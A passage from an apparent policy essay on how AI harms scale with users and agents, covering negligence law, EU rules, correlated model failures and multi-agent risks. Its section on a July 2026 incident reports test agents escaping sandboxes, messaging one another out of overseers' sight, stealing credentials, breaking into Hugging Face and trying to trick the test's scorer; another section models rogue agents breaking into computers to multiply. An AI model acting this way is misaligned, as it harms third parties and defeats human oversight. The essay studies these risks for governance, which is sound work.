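Under negligence law, a company's duty can become stricter as its users multiply, even if the rule doesn't mention users. In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a careful party takes a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose that each year a safeguard costs $5 million, regardless of the number of users, and prevents 10 cents of expected harm per user. Reasonable care would require the safeguard only above 50 million users. With 10 million users, it would prevent just $1 million of expected harm, but with 100 million it would prevent $10 million, and a company that went without it would be careless.

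The effect depends on the safeguard having a fixed cost, as much software does. A human reviewer who costs 20 cents per user and prevents 10 cents of harm per user fails this test at any number of users. The effect also depends on injured people suing and winning. If only one in 100 recovers their losses, a company that looks only at its legal bills will treat the safeguard as saving a tenth of a cent per user, and will install it at 5 billion users instead of 50 million.

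EU law explicitly refers to the number of users. Article 3(65) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model.

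The Act doesn't define "reach", but Annex XIII, which lists criteria for the European Commission to use when designating a model, partly indicates what it means. The Commission is to presume that a model has a high impact due to its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion with no threshold. Both criteria suit hosted models with accounts better than open-weight models, which people can often download and run without registering.

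Reach is a secondary route into this category. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a number that doesn't change when the model gains users. An unremarkable chatbot can therefore spread widely without triggering the presumption. The Commission could still designate the underlying model if it judged the model's impact equivalent to that of a model with high-impact capabilities. The same list of duties applies to every model in the category, whether it has 10 million users or a billion.

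The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers users in more detail. Appendix 1 of its safety and security chapter lists dependence on reach among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. It also lists the numbers of business users and end-users as a source of risk, along with others such as interaction with other AI systems. End-users include people who use another company's product that contains the model, so the count could include the customers of all 20,000 small health firms. But the Code doesn't tie any specific safeguard to a specific number of users, so a provider has to consider its user numbers and decide what they imply.

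The DSA sets a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Online platforms and search engines that reach it face stricter duties once the Commission designates them. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, including assessing and mitigating risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* also lists independent annual audits and fines of up to 6% of global turnover.

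The EU's classification of ChatGPT and Roblox under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is good evidence that duties can grow with use. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, tied the higher standard to the services' "large impact on our citizens and society", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. But the duties follow user numbers only loosely. Roblox, the games platform, entered the tier with roughly 46.6 million users and ChatGPT with about 159 million, yet both now have the same formal status. The DSA has no higher tier for a service whose user numbers double again.

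Supporters of the DSA could reply that the duties are flexible within the tier. A company's risk assessment must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, and its countermeasures must be effective. A service with three times as many users and the same harm rate should therefore have to do more. Whether it does will depend on how demanding the Commission and the auditors are, and ChatGPT hasn't yet been through a full cycle of assessment and audit.

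The stricter duties also take effect late. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million average monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, nearly three times the threshold. The Commission then had to decide whether a service that composes answers instead of listing links was a search engine. The compliance deadline is about 15 months after the disclosure. If a service doubled its users in that time and harm per user stayed constant, its total harm would double before the stricter duties began.

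The user count covers ChatGPT's search function, and many of the conversations behind the lawsuits may never have involved a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users are only some of its users, and that the chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet settled this. If the chat function isn't treated that way, the EU's main duty tied to user numbers might not cover a conversation about suicide in which ChatGPT did not search the web.

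### Jurisdiction and an acceptable level of harm

By December 2026 OpenAI had to answer for ChatGPT to the Commission, to nine states' attorneys general in their own courts, and to the judge handling the coordinated cases in San Francisco. Each was dealing with one company and its products. If the working paper's claim is only that existing institutions can address proportional harm without new rules on how agents interact, these cases support it, at least for hosted chatbots. The 20,000 small firms and the altered copy on a home computer are harder cases, but rules on how agents interact wouldn't help with those either.

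Having jurisdiction over a harm means that somebody can investigate it, sue over it or order a remedy. Keeping it acceptably low means that the amount of harm stays under a limit that somebody has chosen. Call this limit on total harm L. With n users, the harm rate r must satisfy

r ≤ L/n.

Suppose a service with 45 million users just meets a limit on total harm. If it grows to 159 million users, its rate of harm per user must be 72% lower to stay within that limit. None of the DSA, the AI Act and SB 243 sets such a limit for chatbots or requires the rate to fall by a stated amount as the number of users grows. A damages award compensates one injured person and makes harm more expensive, but it doesn't limit the total.

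It may be better for a regulator to limit the rate of harm per user and let the total rise, because a chatbot's benefits also grow with its users. If each user gets the same benefit at the same risk, the product is as worthwhile for the hundred-millionth user as for the first. This argument is more convincing when the people at risk are adults who chose the product and understand the risk than when they are children or the victims of somebody else's fake images. The argument also concerns only the risk to each person, while hospitals and crisis services have to cope with the total harm.

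Either kind of limit requires a regulator to set a number and a provider to measure against it. The Commission will soon be in a good position to ask for that measurement, because OpenAI will owe it a risk assessment and an independent audit. OpenAI could report how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, how certain it is of that figure and how many EU users it has. The Commission would still have to decide how many people can acceptably be affected each year.

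## Many copies of one model failing at the same time

Copies of one AI model are prone to *correlated failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause, without influencing one another. The copies have the same flaws and often receive the same updates, so their failures can cluster in time. Clustering can greatly change the demands on the people who deal with the damage, even if the same number of people are harmed in a year. For example, one product might cause 1,000 failures every day, while another causes 11,000 on one day in eleven and none on the other days.

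Correlated failure is hard to classify as either a proliferation risk or a multi-agent risk. No agent affects another, and the average number of failures grows in proportion to the number of copies. But because the copies can fail at the same time, the worst days can have far more failures than one would expect from the average.

### Why a small correlation matters

Suppose a million homes each have an AI agent that controls the heating, and all the agents are copies of one model. Let n be the number of copies, p the chance that any given copy fails on a given day, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the failures of any two copies. The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two copies always fail together.

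The average number of failures a day is np, whatever the value of ρ. The variance, which measures how widely the daily total spreads around that average, is

n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

A single copy counts as 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't, and the variance of that count is p(1 − p). If n copies fail independently, their variances add up to n p(1 − p). The term (n − 1)ρ accounts for the correlation between each copy's failures and those of the n − 1 others. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and it is roughly how far a day's total typically falls from the average.

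If n is 1,000,000 and p is 0.001, an average of 1,000 agents fail each day. The standard deviation is about 32 when ρ is 0, and about 3,160 when ρ is 0.01. A correlation this small would be hard to notice between any two homes, but it makes the standard deviation about a hundred times larger because each home is correlated with nearly a million others.

| Copies (n) | Average failures a day | Standard deviation, ρ = 0 | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.01 |
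|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 3 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 3,160 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 45 | 6,320 |

When copies fail independently, adding copies makes the total number of failures more predictable relative to its size. With a correlation of 0.01 between failures, this benefit almost disappears, and going from one million copies to two million doubles both the average number of failures and the standard deviation.

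A shared fault that occurs one day in eleven and disables 1.1% of the copies would produce this correlation. 11,000 homes would lose their heating on those days, and none on other days. The same average and correlation also fit a model that fails in about 990 homes on an ordinary day and in all million homes once in 100,000 days, or about once in 270 years. A planner who knows only n, p and ρ therefore can't tell how bad the worst day will be.

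Suppose the country's heating engineers can repair 3,000 systems a day, and unrelated failures almost never exceed that number. If a shared fault disables 11,000 systems at once, 8,000 households have to wait beyond the first day, and the last get their heating back on the fourth. Hospitals and courts have the same difficulty because they can't quickly add many beds or judges. Patients who wait may also get sicker, so overload can make harm grow faster than the number of failures.

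A rule that limits the failure rate to one in 1,000 per day would treat all these patterns alike. To tell them apart, a regulator needs to know when failures happened as well as how many there were.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The conversations had all become more flattering because they ran on the same altered model, not because they had influenced one another.

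The number of users barely changed over those few days, so this was a jump in the harm rate, r, that reached everyone at once. Nobody knows how many people were harmed. OpenAI said afterwards that it had no specific test for flattery before release, and that the small number of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Trying an update on a few users first can therefore miss a fault that users enjoy.

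### Evidence from hiring and from exam questions

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that an unexpected event will make them all fail at once, as one disease can destroy a field of identical crops. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing unexpected happens.

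In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently, so the firm could have hired that evaluator's first choice whenever the other firm had not already hired that person.

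The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must still be better, on average, than the second choice on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival has chosen from a less accurate list. If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use, whatever its rival does. Yet the two firms would hire better people overall if both used human evaluators.

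A perfect algorithm would avoid this loss by giving the firms the two best candidates. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss of total welfare in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to total welfare in that market. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

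Both results are about theoretical markets and don't establish how similar real AI models are. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models that both answered a question wrongly had picked the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
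|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. If that pattern continues, the best models will become worse backups for one another as they improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found the same tendency in a specialised field. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, so a law firm would have done better using that model than taking a majority vote of all 15, although it would have had to know in advance which model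 was best.

These percentages are not values of ρ, because ρ measures whether two copies fail on the same occasion, while these studies measure whether models that have already failed made the same mistake. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so any competent model may choose them. Copies in daily use also answer different people's questions, so even identical copies don't necessarily fail at the same time.

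Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the employers used a varied mix of language models, around 20% got none. If they had all used the same model, the same quarter of applicants would have got every interview and the other 75% none.

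Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so rejecting them everywhere isn't necessarily a failure. The results also changed when Kim and colleagues limited each employer to one hire. Applicants who found a job then got employers they liked better, on average, under a single shared model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. In the markets that used language models, employers hired the strongest applicants when they used the latest model from each company, even though those models were more alike than a random mix, because their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

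### Whether correlated failure is a multi-agent risk

Hammond and colleagues list "homogeneity and correlated failures" under network effects, one of their seven risk factors for multi-agent systems. They picture a network in which a few models each underlie a very large number of agents, so a flaw in one model reaches every agent built on it. They expect the problem to be worse when models have overlapping training data or learn from other models' output.

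*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among six ways that multi-agent systems fail. Its example is a bank-fraud system with five specialised agents, all variants of one model. Criminals find wording that the model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Five agents that each missed 10% of frauds would all miss the same fraud only one time in 100,000 if their errors were independent, but one time in ten if they always missed the same frauds.

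Neither group's account requires agents to influence one another. Reid and colleagues attribute monoculture failures to how a system is specified and contrast them with conformity bias, in which agents persuade one another of an error. In their 2026 report, they no longer list monoculture as a failure in its own right but treat it as a risk factor that makes other failures more likely, such as an error that passes unchecked from one agent to the next.

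The opposing view is that correlated failure is a supplier-concentration problem. If one manufacturer's faulty brakes end up in a million cars, regulators ask why so many cars depended on one part and how fast the manufacturer can recall it, and nobody calls the cars a multi-agent system. On this view, regulators should ask the same questions about a million heating agents with the same flaw. The GPT-4o update is an even clearer example, because it could have happened with a single hosted chatbot that never interacted with another AI system. It therefore falls outside the scope Hammond and colleagues set for their survey.

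When the copies are separate, the supplier-concentration view fits the facts better than the multi-agent label, and rules on how agents interact would not help the million homes. A supporter of the multi-agent label can answer that nobody will find the problem by examining one copy. That is true of the brakes too, and it shows only that somebody has to look at all the copies together, not that the copies affect one another.

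But some effects of monoculture depend on what other firms or agents do. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a candidate hired by one firm is no longer available to the other, so the firms interfere with each other even though they never communicate. In the fraud system, the bank relies on the agents as checks on one another, so each agent's value depends on how it differs from the rest. A shared model can therefore cause a supplier problem in one setting and a multi-agent problem in another.

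*Multi-Agent AI Risk Topology Framework* would leave separate copies of a model to single-agent governance, because doubling the number of copies only doubles the average harm. This avoids the mistake of applying rules about interaction to agents that don't interact, but it overlooks how far the harm can vary from that average. Existing rules can overlook this too. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have done relatively little to analyse what happens when several firms share an algorithm. Each firm could pass its own audit while all of them rejected the same applicants.

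### Remedies, and who can deliver them

A single provider can release an update in stages, starting with a few users. If a heating update with the 1.1% fault went to 10,000 homes before the rest, about 110 would lose their heating instead of 11,000, and the engineers could repair them all the same day. Hammond and colleagues recommend gradual updates for this reason.

Staged release helps only with faults that an update introduces and that appear quickly. The fraud agents' blind spot was already in the underlying model, and a new trick by criminals could expose it in every copy on the same day. A provider may also go ahead with a harmful update if its first users react well, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

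A single provider can also roll a model back to an earlier version if it hosts the model or can control the installed copies. Rollback limits how long a fault lasts, but only if the earlier version doesn't share the fault, and it can't undo everything an agent has done. Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints during long tasks so that an organisation can return its agents to a known good state, but warn that the organisation can't reverse an action alone once it has reached another organisation. For example, a provider that restores an earlier model may still be unable to recover a payment that the faulty one sent.

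A regulator could require staged release and rollback under ordinary single-agent governance, since both are duties on one provider. Supplier diversity, however, requires more than one independent provider. A single provider could offer several models, but they would probably share training data, staff and methods.

Suppose four suppliers each serve 250,000 of the million homes. On one day in eleven, independently of the others, each supplier has a fault that makes 1.1% of its agents fail. The average is still 1,000 failures a day, but the standard deviation falls by half, from about 3,160 to 1,580. At least one supplier has a fault on 32% of days instead of 9%, but one supplier's fault now affects only 2,750 homes, which the engineers can handle. They are overloaded only when two or more suppliers have faults on the same day, which happens on about 4% of days. Leaving aside backlogs from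 earlier days, the average number of households that miss a same-day repair falls from about 730 a day to 120.

This calculation assumes that the suppliers' faults are unrelated, but the evidence on shared mistakes gives reason to doubt it. If the correlation between homes with different suppliers were 0.005, half the correlation between homes with the same supplier, the standard deviation would fall only to about 2,500. Buyers also can't tell from brand names whether suppliers' faults are unrelated. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

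A company that uses AI can still diversify within its own operations. The bank could build some of its fraud agents on a different model, after testing whether that model catches frauds that the others miss. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to check which of their agents share a base model, training data or prompts. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already hold the data needed to compare models' mistakes, so testing need not be expensive. But if the alternative model is less accurate, diversifying can lead to more failures on average. If switching half the homes to another supplier raised the average failure rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, an extra 200 homes would lose their heating on an average day, though there would be fewer very bad days.

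Individual buyers have little reason to accept that cost, because one household's choice of supplier would barely shorten the queue for engineers. A concentration limit would override their choices by capping the share of an important service that may depend on one model. Only a public authority, or a body with power over the whole market, could set and enforce such a limit. A single provider could turn customers away, but it would lose revenue and couldn't stop them from going to a rival that used the same underlying model.

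The authority would have to count underlying models instead of brands. The 20,000 small firms with health chatbots would look like a highly competitive market even if they all rented the same model, and a cap on each firm's share would not reduce their reliance on it. Hammond and colleagues point to "ecosystem graphs", public records of which products depend on which models and datasets, as one way to show these links. With such a record, the authority could start with services where a backlog is dangerous, such as hospitals, and leave people free to use the same model for writing emails.

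## Harm that grows faster than the number of users or agents

When a shared fault disables 11,000 heating agents in one day, households wait longer because they all need the same few engineers. A shared service can also run short without a shared fault, because more people use AI. Harm can then grow faster than the number of users, as it did when the chatbot's newcomers were more vulnerable than its first users.

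Harm can grow faster than the number of users or agents in three other ways: each agent may interact with more and more others, a large group may manage what a small one can't, and people may change their behaviour once AI use is common. *Multi-Agent AI Risk Topology Framework* would include all of this harm in its multi-agent framework, but the remedies differ, and some of the harm involves no interaction between AI agents.

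### Overload of a shared service

Suppose a few volunteers check reports of security flaws in a free program. They can check ten reports a week on average, and five arrive. Their load, u, is the arrival rate divided by the rate at which they can check reports, so here it is 50%.

If reports arrive at random and take a random time to check, a short argument gives the average number of open reports, including the one that the team is checking. Over a long period, the number of open reports must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back. For the two to balance, the share of time with k + 1 open reports must be u times the share with k. The shares for 0, 1, 2 and more open reports are therefore (1 − u), (1 − u)u, (1 − u)u² and so on, and the average is

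u/(1 − u).

| Reports a week | Load | Average open reports | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 45% | 0.8 | 1.3 days |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 1.4 days |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 7 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 weeks |

Suppose one report a week describes a real flaw and the rest are worthless. If the number of reports doubles from 4.5 to 9 a week, the average time before the team confirms a real flaw rises more than fivefold, although the program has no more flaws than before. At ten or more reports a week, the backlog never levels off.

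AI makes it easy to write a plausible report of a security flaw, but somebody still has to check it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, ended the project's payments for finding security flaws at the end of January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them AI-written. By April he was describing fewer worthless reports but a new flood in which many were good, and checking them took him hours a day. Ending the payments removed a reason to send worthless reports, but good ones also take time to check. The delay they cause has to be weighed against the flaws they reveal that nobody would otherwise have found.

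The queue formula only roughly describes curl, whose maintainers can work in parallel, reject obvious fakes quickly or put in extra hours. But it explains why a team can cope with growth for a long time and then fall far behind after a small further increase.

This is interference, because each report delays the others. But AI agents don't have to respond to one another for it to happen, and people who paste a chatbot's answer into a form can cause the overload by themselves. The team can limit how many reports each person sends, ask for a deposit, or recruit more people. If it could check 20 reports a week, nine a week would use only 45% of its capacity, and an answer would take about 15 hours on average. The AI provider is less able to help, because it doesn't know how many reports the team receives from elsewhere.

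### Contact between agents

If all agents meet each other, doubling their number from 100 to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900, whereas contacts only double if each agent meets a fixed number of others. The difference is larger when agents pass mistakes on. Suppose one agent in 50 makes a mistake, and an agent with a mistake has a 0.4% chance of passing it to each agent it meets. If all agents meet, an agent in a group of 100 passes its mistake to about 0.4 others on average (99 × 0.004). Those agents can pass it on in turn, so each original mistake affects about 1.7 agents, including the one that made it (1/(1 − 0.396)). In a group of 200, each affects about 4.9. There are also twice as many original mistakes, so the number of affected agents rises from about 3 to about 20. If each agent met only six others, each original mistake would affect about 1.02 agents in a group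 of any size.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much exchange real teams of agents need by counting turns, each a round of reasoning and response. In their fitted curve, the number of turns grows as (n + 0.5) to the power 1.724, where n is the number of agents. Doubling a team from three agents to six nearly triples the turns, from about 24 to 69. This growth is more than proportional, but less than the fourfold increase that counting pairs of agents would suggest when a large group doubles.

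The curve combines very different team designs, and its values for six or more agents are extrapolations. Among three-agent teams, those whose members worked separately averaged 11.4 turns, while those whose members debated one another averaged 26.1. Turns also aren't harms, although each one is a chance to introduce or catch an error.

An organisation that runs its own agents can therefore limit this kind of growth by deciding which agents may communicate. Routing all messages through one coordinator gives 100 agents 100 links instead of 4,950, but the coordinator's mistakes can then reach every agent. On the open internet, nobody decides which agents may communicate, and an agent may meet whichever agents other people have deployed.

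### What a larger group can do

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model an extreme case in which agents pursuing goals their developers didn't intend break into computers and use them to run more agents. They ask when such a population would die out and when it would keep growing.

Start with N agents that work alone. In each period, each agent has a probability q of a successful break-in, and a success adds κ (kappa) new agents on average. The population also loses a fraction μ (mu) of its members, for example because defenders shut them down. The expected change is

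N(κq − μ).

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. A population of ten agents would grow or shrink at the same percentage rate as one of ten thousand, so there is no critical size.

Now suppose the agents pool their discoveries and make one joint attempt per period, which succeeds with probability p(N). After a success, every member can add κ agents, so the expected change is

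N[κp(N) − μ].

If p(N) rises with the size of the group, a large group can grow where a small one would die out. With κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, the group needs a 20% chance of success to replace its losses. In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, so they would gain 0.8 agents per period and lose 1.6. A group of 1,000 agents that are individually no more capable would succeed about 22% of the time, so it would gain about 111 and lose 100. The critical size, above which the group grows, is about 463. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, in which a species dies out below a certain number because its members depend on cooperation.

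To get p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through branching choices. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, while searching deeper resolves a constant share of the cases that have failed so far. If total useful work is proportional to the number of agents, then

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β).

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of the tested size N₀, and β (beta) measures how much collaboration helps. In the illustration, β is 0.035, so doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%. This small gain still produces a critical size because it accumulates over many doublings.

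The critical size depends heavily on how much useful work extra agents add. Crawley and Tanaka work through several possibilities with the other numbers unchanged:

| Total useful work as agents are added | When the population grows |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to their number | Above about 463 agents |
| Rises more slowly, as N to the power 0.72 | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off at a bottleneck | Above about 550 |
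| Rises, then falls because of congestion | Only between about 761 and 2,610 |

If a bottleneck is combined with a β below about 0.026, no population grows at any size.

They describe the work as a "toy theory" and don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. Their assumptions include an unchanging mix of agents, an unlimited supply of computers and a constant loss rate. The constant loss rate is doubtful because a larger group may be easier to detect, and they suggest letting the rate vary with group size as an extension.

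The result depends even more on the assumption that one joint success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. That makes sense if a break-in lets every member launch copies. But a stolen account may have room for only eight more agents, however many took part. A group of 1,000 would then gain fewer than two agents per period on average (8 × 0.22) and lose 100, so a large group would shrink and there would be no critical size.

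The data can't show which version is right. Crawley and Tanaka estimate β from OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Their estimates range from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on the reasoning setting. In their illustration, the critical size would be about 1,780 agents at the lowest value and about 88 at the highest. Each estimate rests on three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka warn that many other curves would fit. The test also doesn't measure whether agents can add others to the population.

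Experiments on ordinary tasks suggest that adding agents doesn't always help. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four team designs across 260 configurations. The teams did 0.3% worse on average, but results varied widely. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better on financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Teams whose agents worked separately did 70% worse on planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before.

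The benefits of adding agents also had limits. When Kim, Gu and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents, one of Google's models did best with seven, and a more capable one peaked at a smaller team size when there was no coordinator. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications, each had the least text to process in teams of around eight, and more in larger teams. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

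These results don't refute the model of break-ins. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave a team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each extra member left the others with less. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, every new agent brings its own budget. They also cite an experiment in which success at reproducing software rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of agents, up to 1,024. Searching for a security flaw may be more like that task than like Minecraft, because many agents can try different routes at once.

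In the team experiments, Kim, Gu and colleagues report that teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, derived from logs of what the agents wrote. Failure rates differed much less. Single agents failed on about 53% of tasks and the separate agents on 63%, or about 1.2 times as many. The separate agents had no contact, so they couldn't mislead one another, and a final step joined their answers without checking them. The 17.2 figure is therefore evidence for checking agents' work, but it doesn't establish that failures multiply as agents interact.

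Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that extra agents seldom helped once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. In the 2026 version of their work, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they call this threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle. It concerns whether a team is worth using for ordinary work, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as a safety limit on group size.

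### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI pooled their discoveries on a much larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, a computing environment with restricted internet access. The agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and then exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet.

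Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help with the test.

In a joint investigation, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small share used the board.

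The agents shared tools, files, stolen credentials and advice on cheating in the test. On July 10, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the others. According to Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one agent later worked out how to obtain data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents were using the method within hours. Agents most often said they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

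Although OpenAI hadn't intended the attack, it controlled all the agents, their sandboxes and the service they used as a message board. The responsible organisation was therefore easy to find, and OpenAI could have intervened earlier. Agents had started leaving one another notes in May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a test in which agents were using the service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet recognise the significance of the agents' communication.

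Rules for a single provider could have required OpenAI to keep the sandboxes separate and to stop the test after such an alert. But a regulator who relied only on tests of one isolated agent would have missed how one agent's discovery became available to hundreds. A rule about interaction between agents was therefore needed, even though a single company could have followed it.

The incident does not establish that harm rises faster than the number of agents, because nobody ran the same test with 600 or 2,400 agents, or with the message board blocked. A larger number of agents can also raise the chance of a break-in without any collaboration. If each of 1,200 agents working alone had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70%. A single agent found the 14 credentials, and nobody knows how much further it would have got without help.

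The count of messages doesn't settle the question either. Twelve hundred agents can form 719,400 pairs, but they sent only about 58 messages and files each. Hundreds of agents could read one post, so the number of posts is a poor measure of how often agents influenced one another.

Crawley and Tanaka count recruiting a running agent as population growth, and by that definition the group on the message board grew. But OpenAI had launched the agents, so the group's growth doesn't measure the agents' ability to acquire computers and multiply. The independent investigation covered little outside July 7 to 13 and didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards.

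### Effects that run through people and institutions

Harm can rise suddenly because of how people react to AI use, even if no AI agent affects another. Suppose an insurer accepts phone videos as evidence of damage. Each week, 1,000 customers send genuine videos, and some fraudsters send AI forgeries that staff can't distinguish from real ones. The insurer keeps accepting videos as long as it believes at least 90% are genuine.

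With 50 forgeries a week, about 95% of the videos are genuine, and the insurer pays 50 false claims. With 100 forgeries, about 91% are genuine, and it pays 100. With 200, 83% are genuine, so the insurer stops accepting videos, and 1,000 honest customers a week can no longer use theirs as evidence. If forgeries then double to 400, little changes, because the insurer already ignores videos. A regulator who measured the harm at 50 and 100 forgeries would find it proportional to the number of forgeries and have no warning of the jump.

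Researchers call this kind of harm *structural risk*. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse focuses attention on the last step before the harm, such as someone misusing a system. This division can miss how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, if AI helps countries locate one another's nuclear weapons, each may fear losing its ability to retaliate and may be quicker to strike in a crisis. This can happen even if nobody misuses the AI and it works as intended.

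*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) extends the idea to feedback loops between AI and society. For example, competition can push companies to release AI faster, and the new products can then intensify the competition. The term "structural risk" describes how harm comes about, so a structural risk need not grow faster than use. The category therefore differs from the working paper's superlinear class, although the example of the insurer's customers would fall into that class when forgeries rise from 100 to 200.

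Rules about how AI agents communicate wouldn't help those customers. A duty on the companies that supply video generators might, if it kept forgeries rare enough for the insurer to keep trusting videos. The insurer could also accept videos only from cameras that attach a secure record of when and where they were made, though this would disadvantage customers with older phones. If safeguards later cut forgeries from 200 a week back to 100, videos would again meet the insurer's standard for reliability, but its managers might take longer to regain their trust in videos than they took to lose it.

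## Harm that arises only when agents respond to one another

*Interaction-only harm* is harm that would not occur if each agent acted alone, such as the overcharge from the two shops' pricing agents. The insurer's honest customers, by contrast, lose out because people send forged videos, whether or not any AI agent reacts to another.

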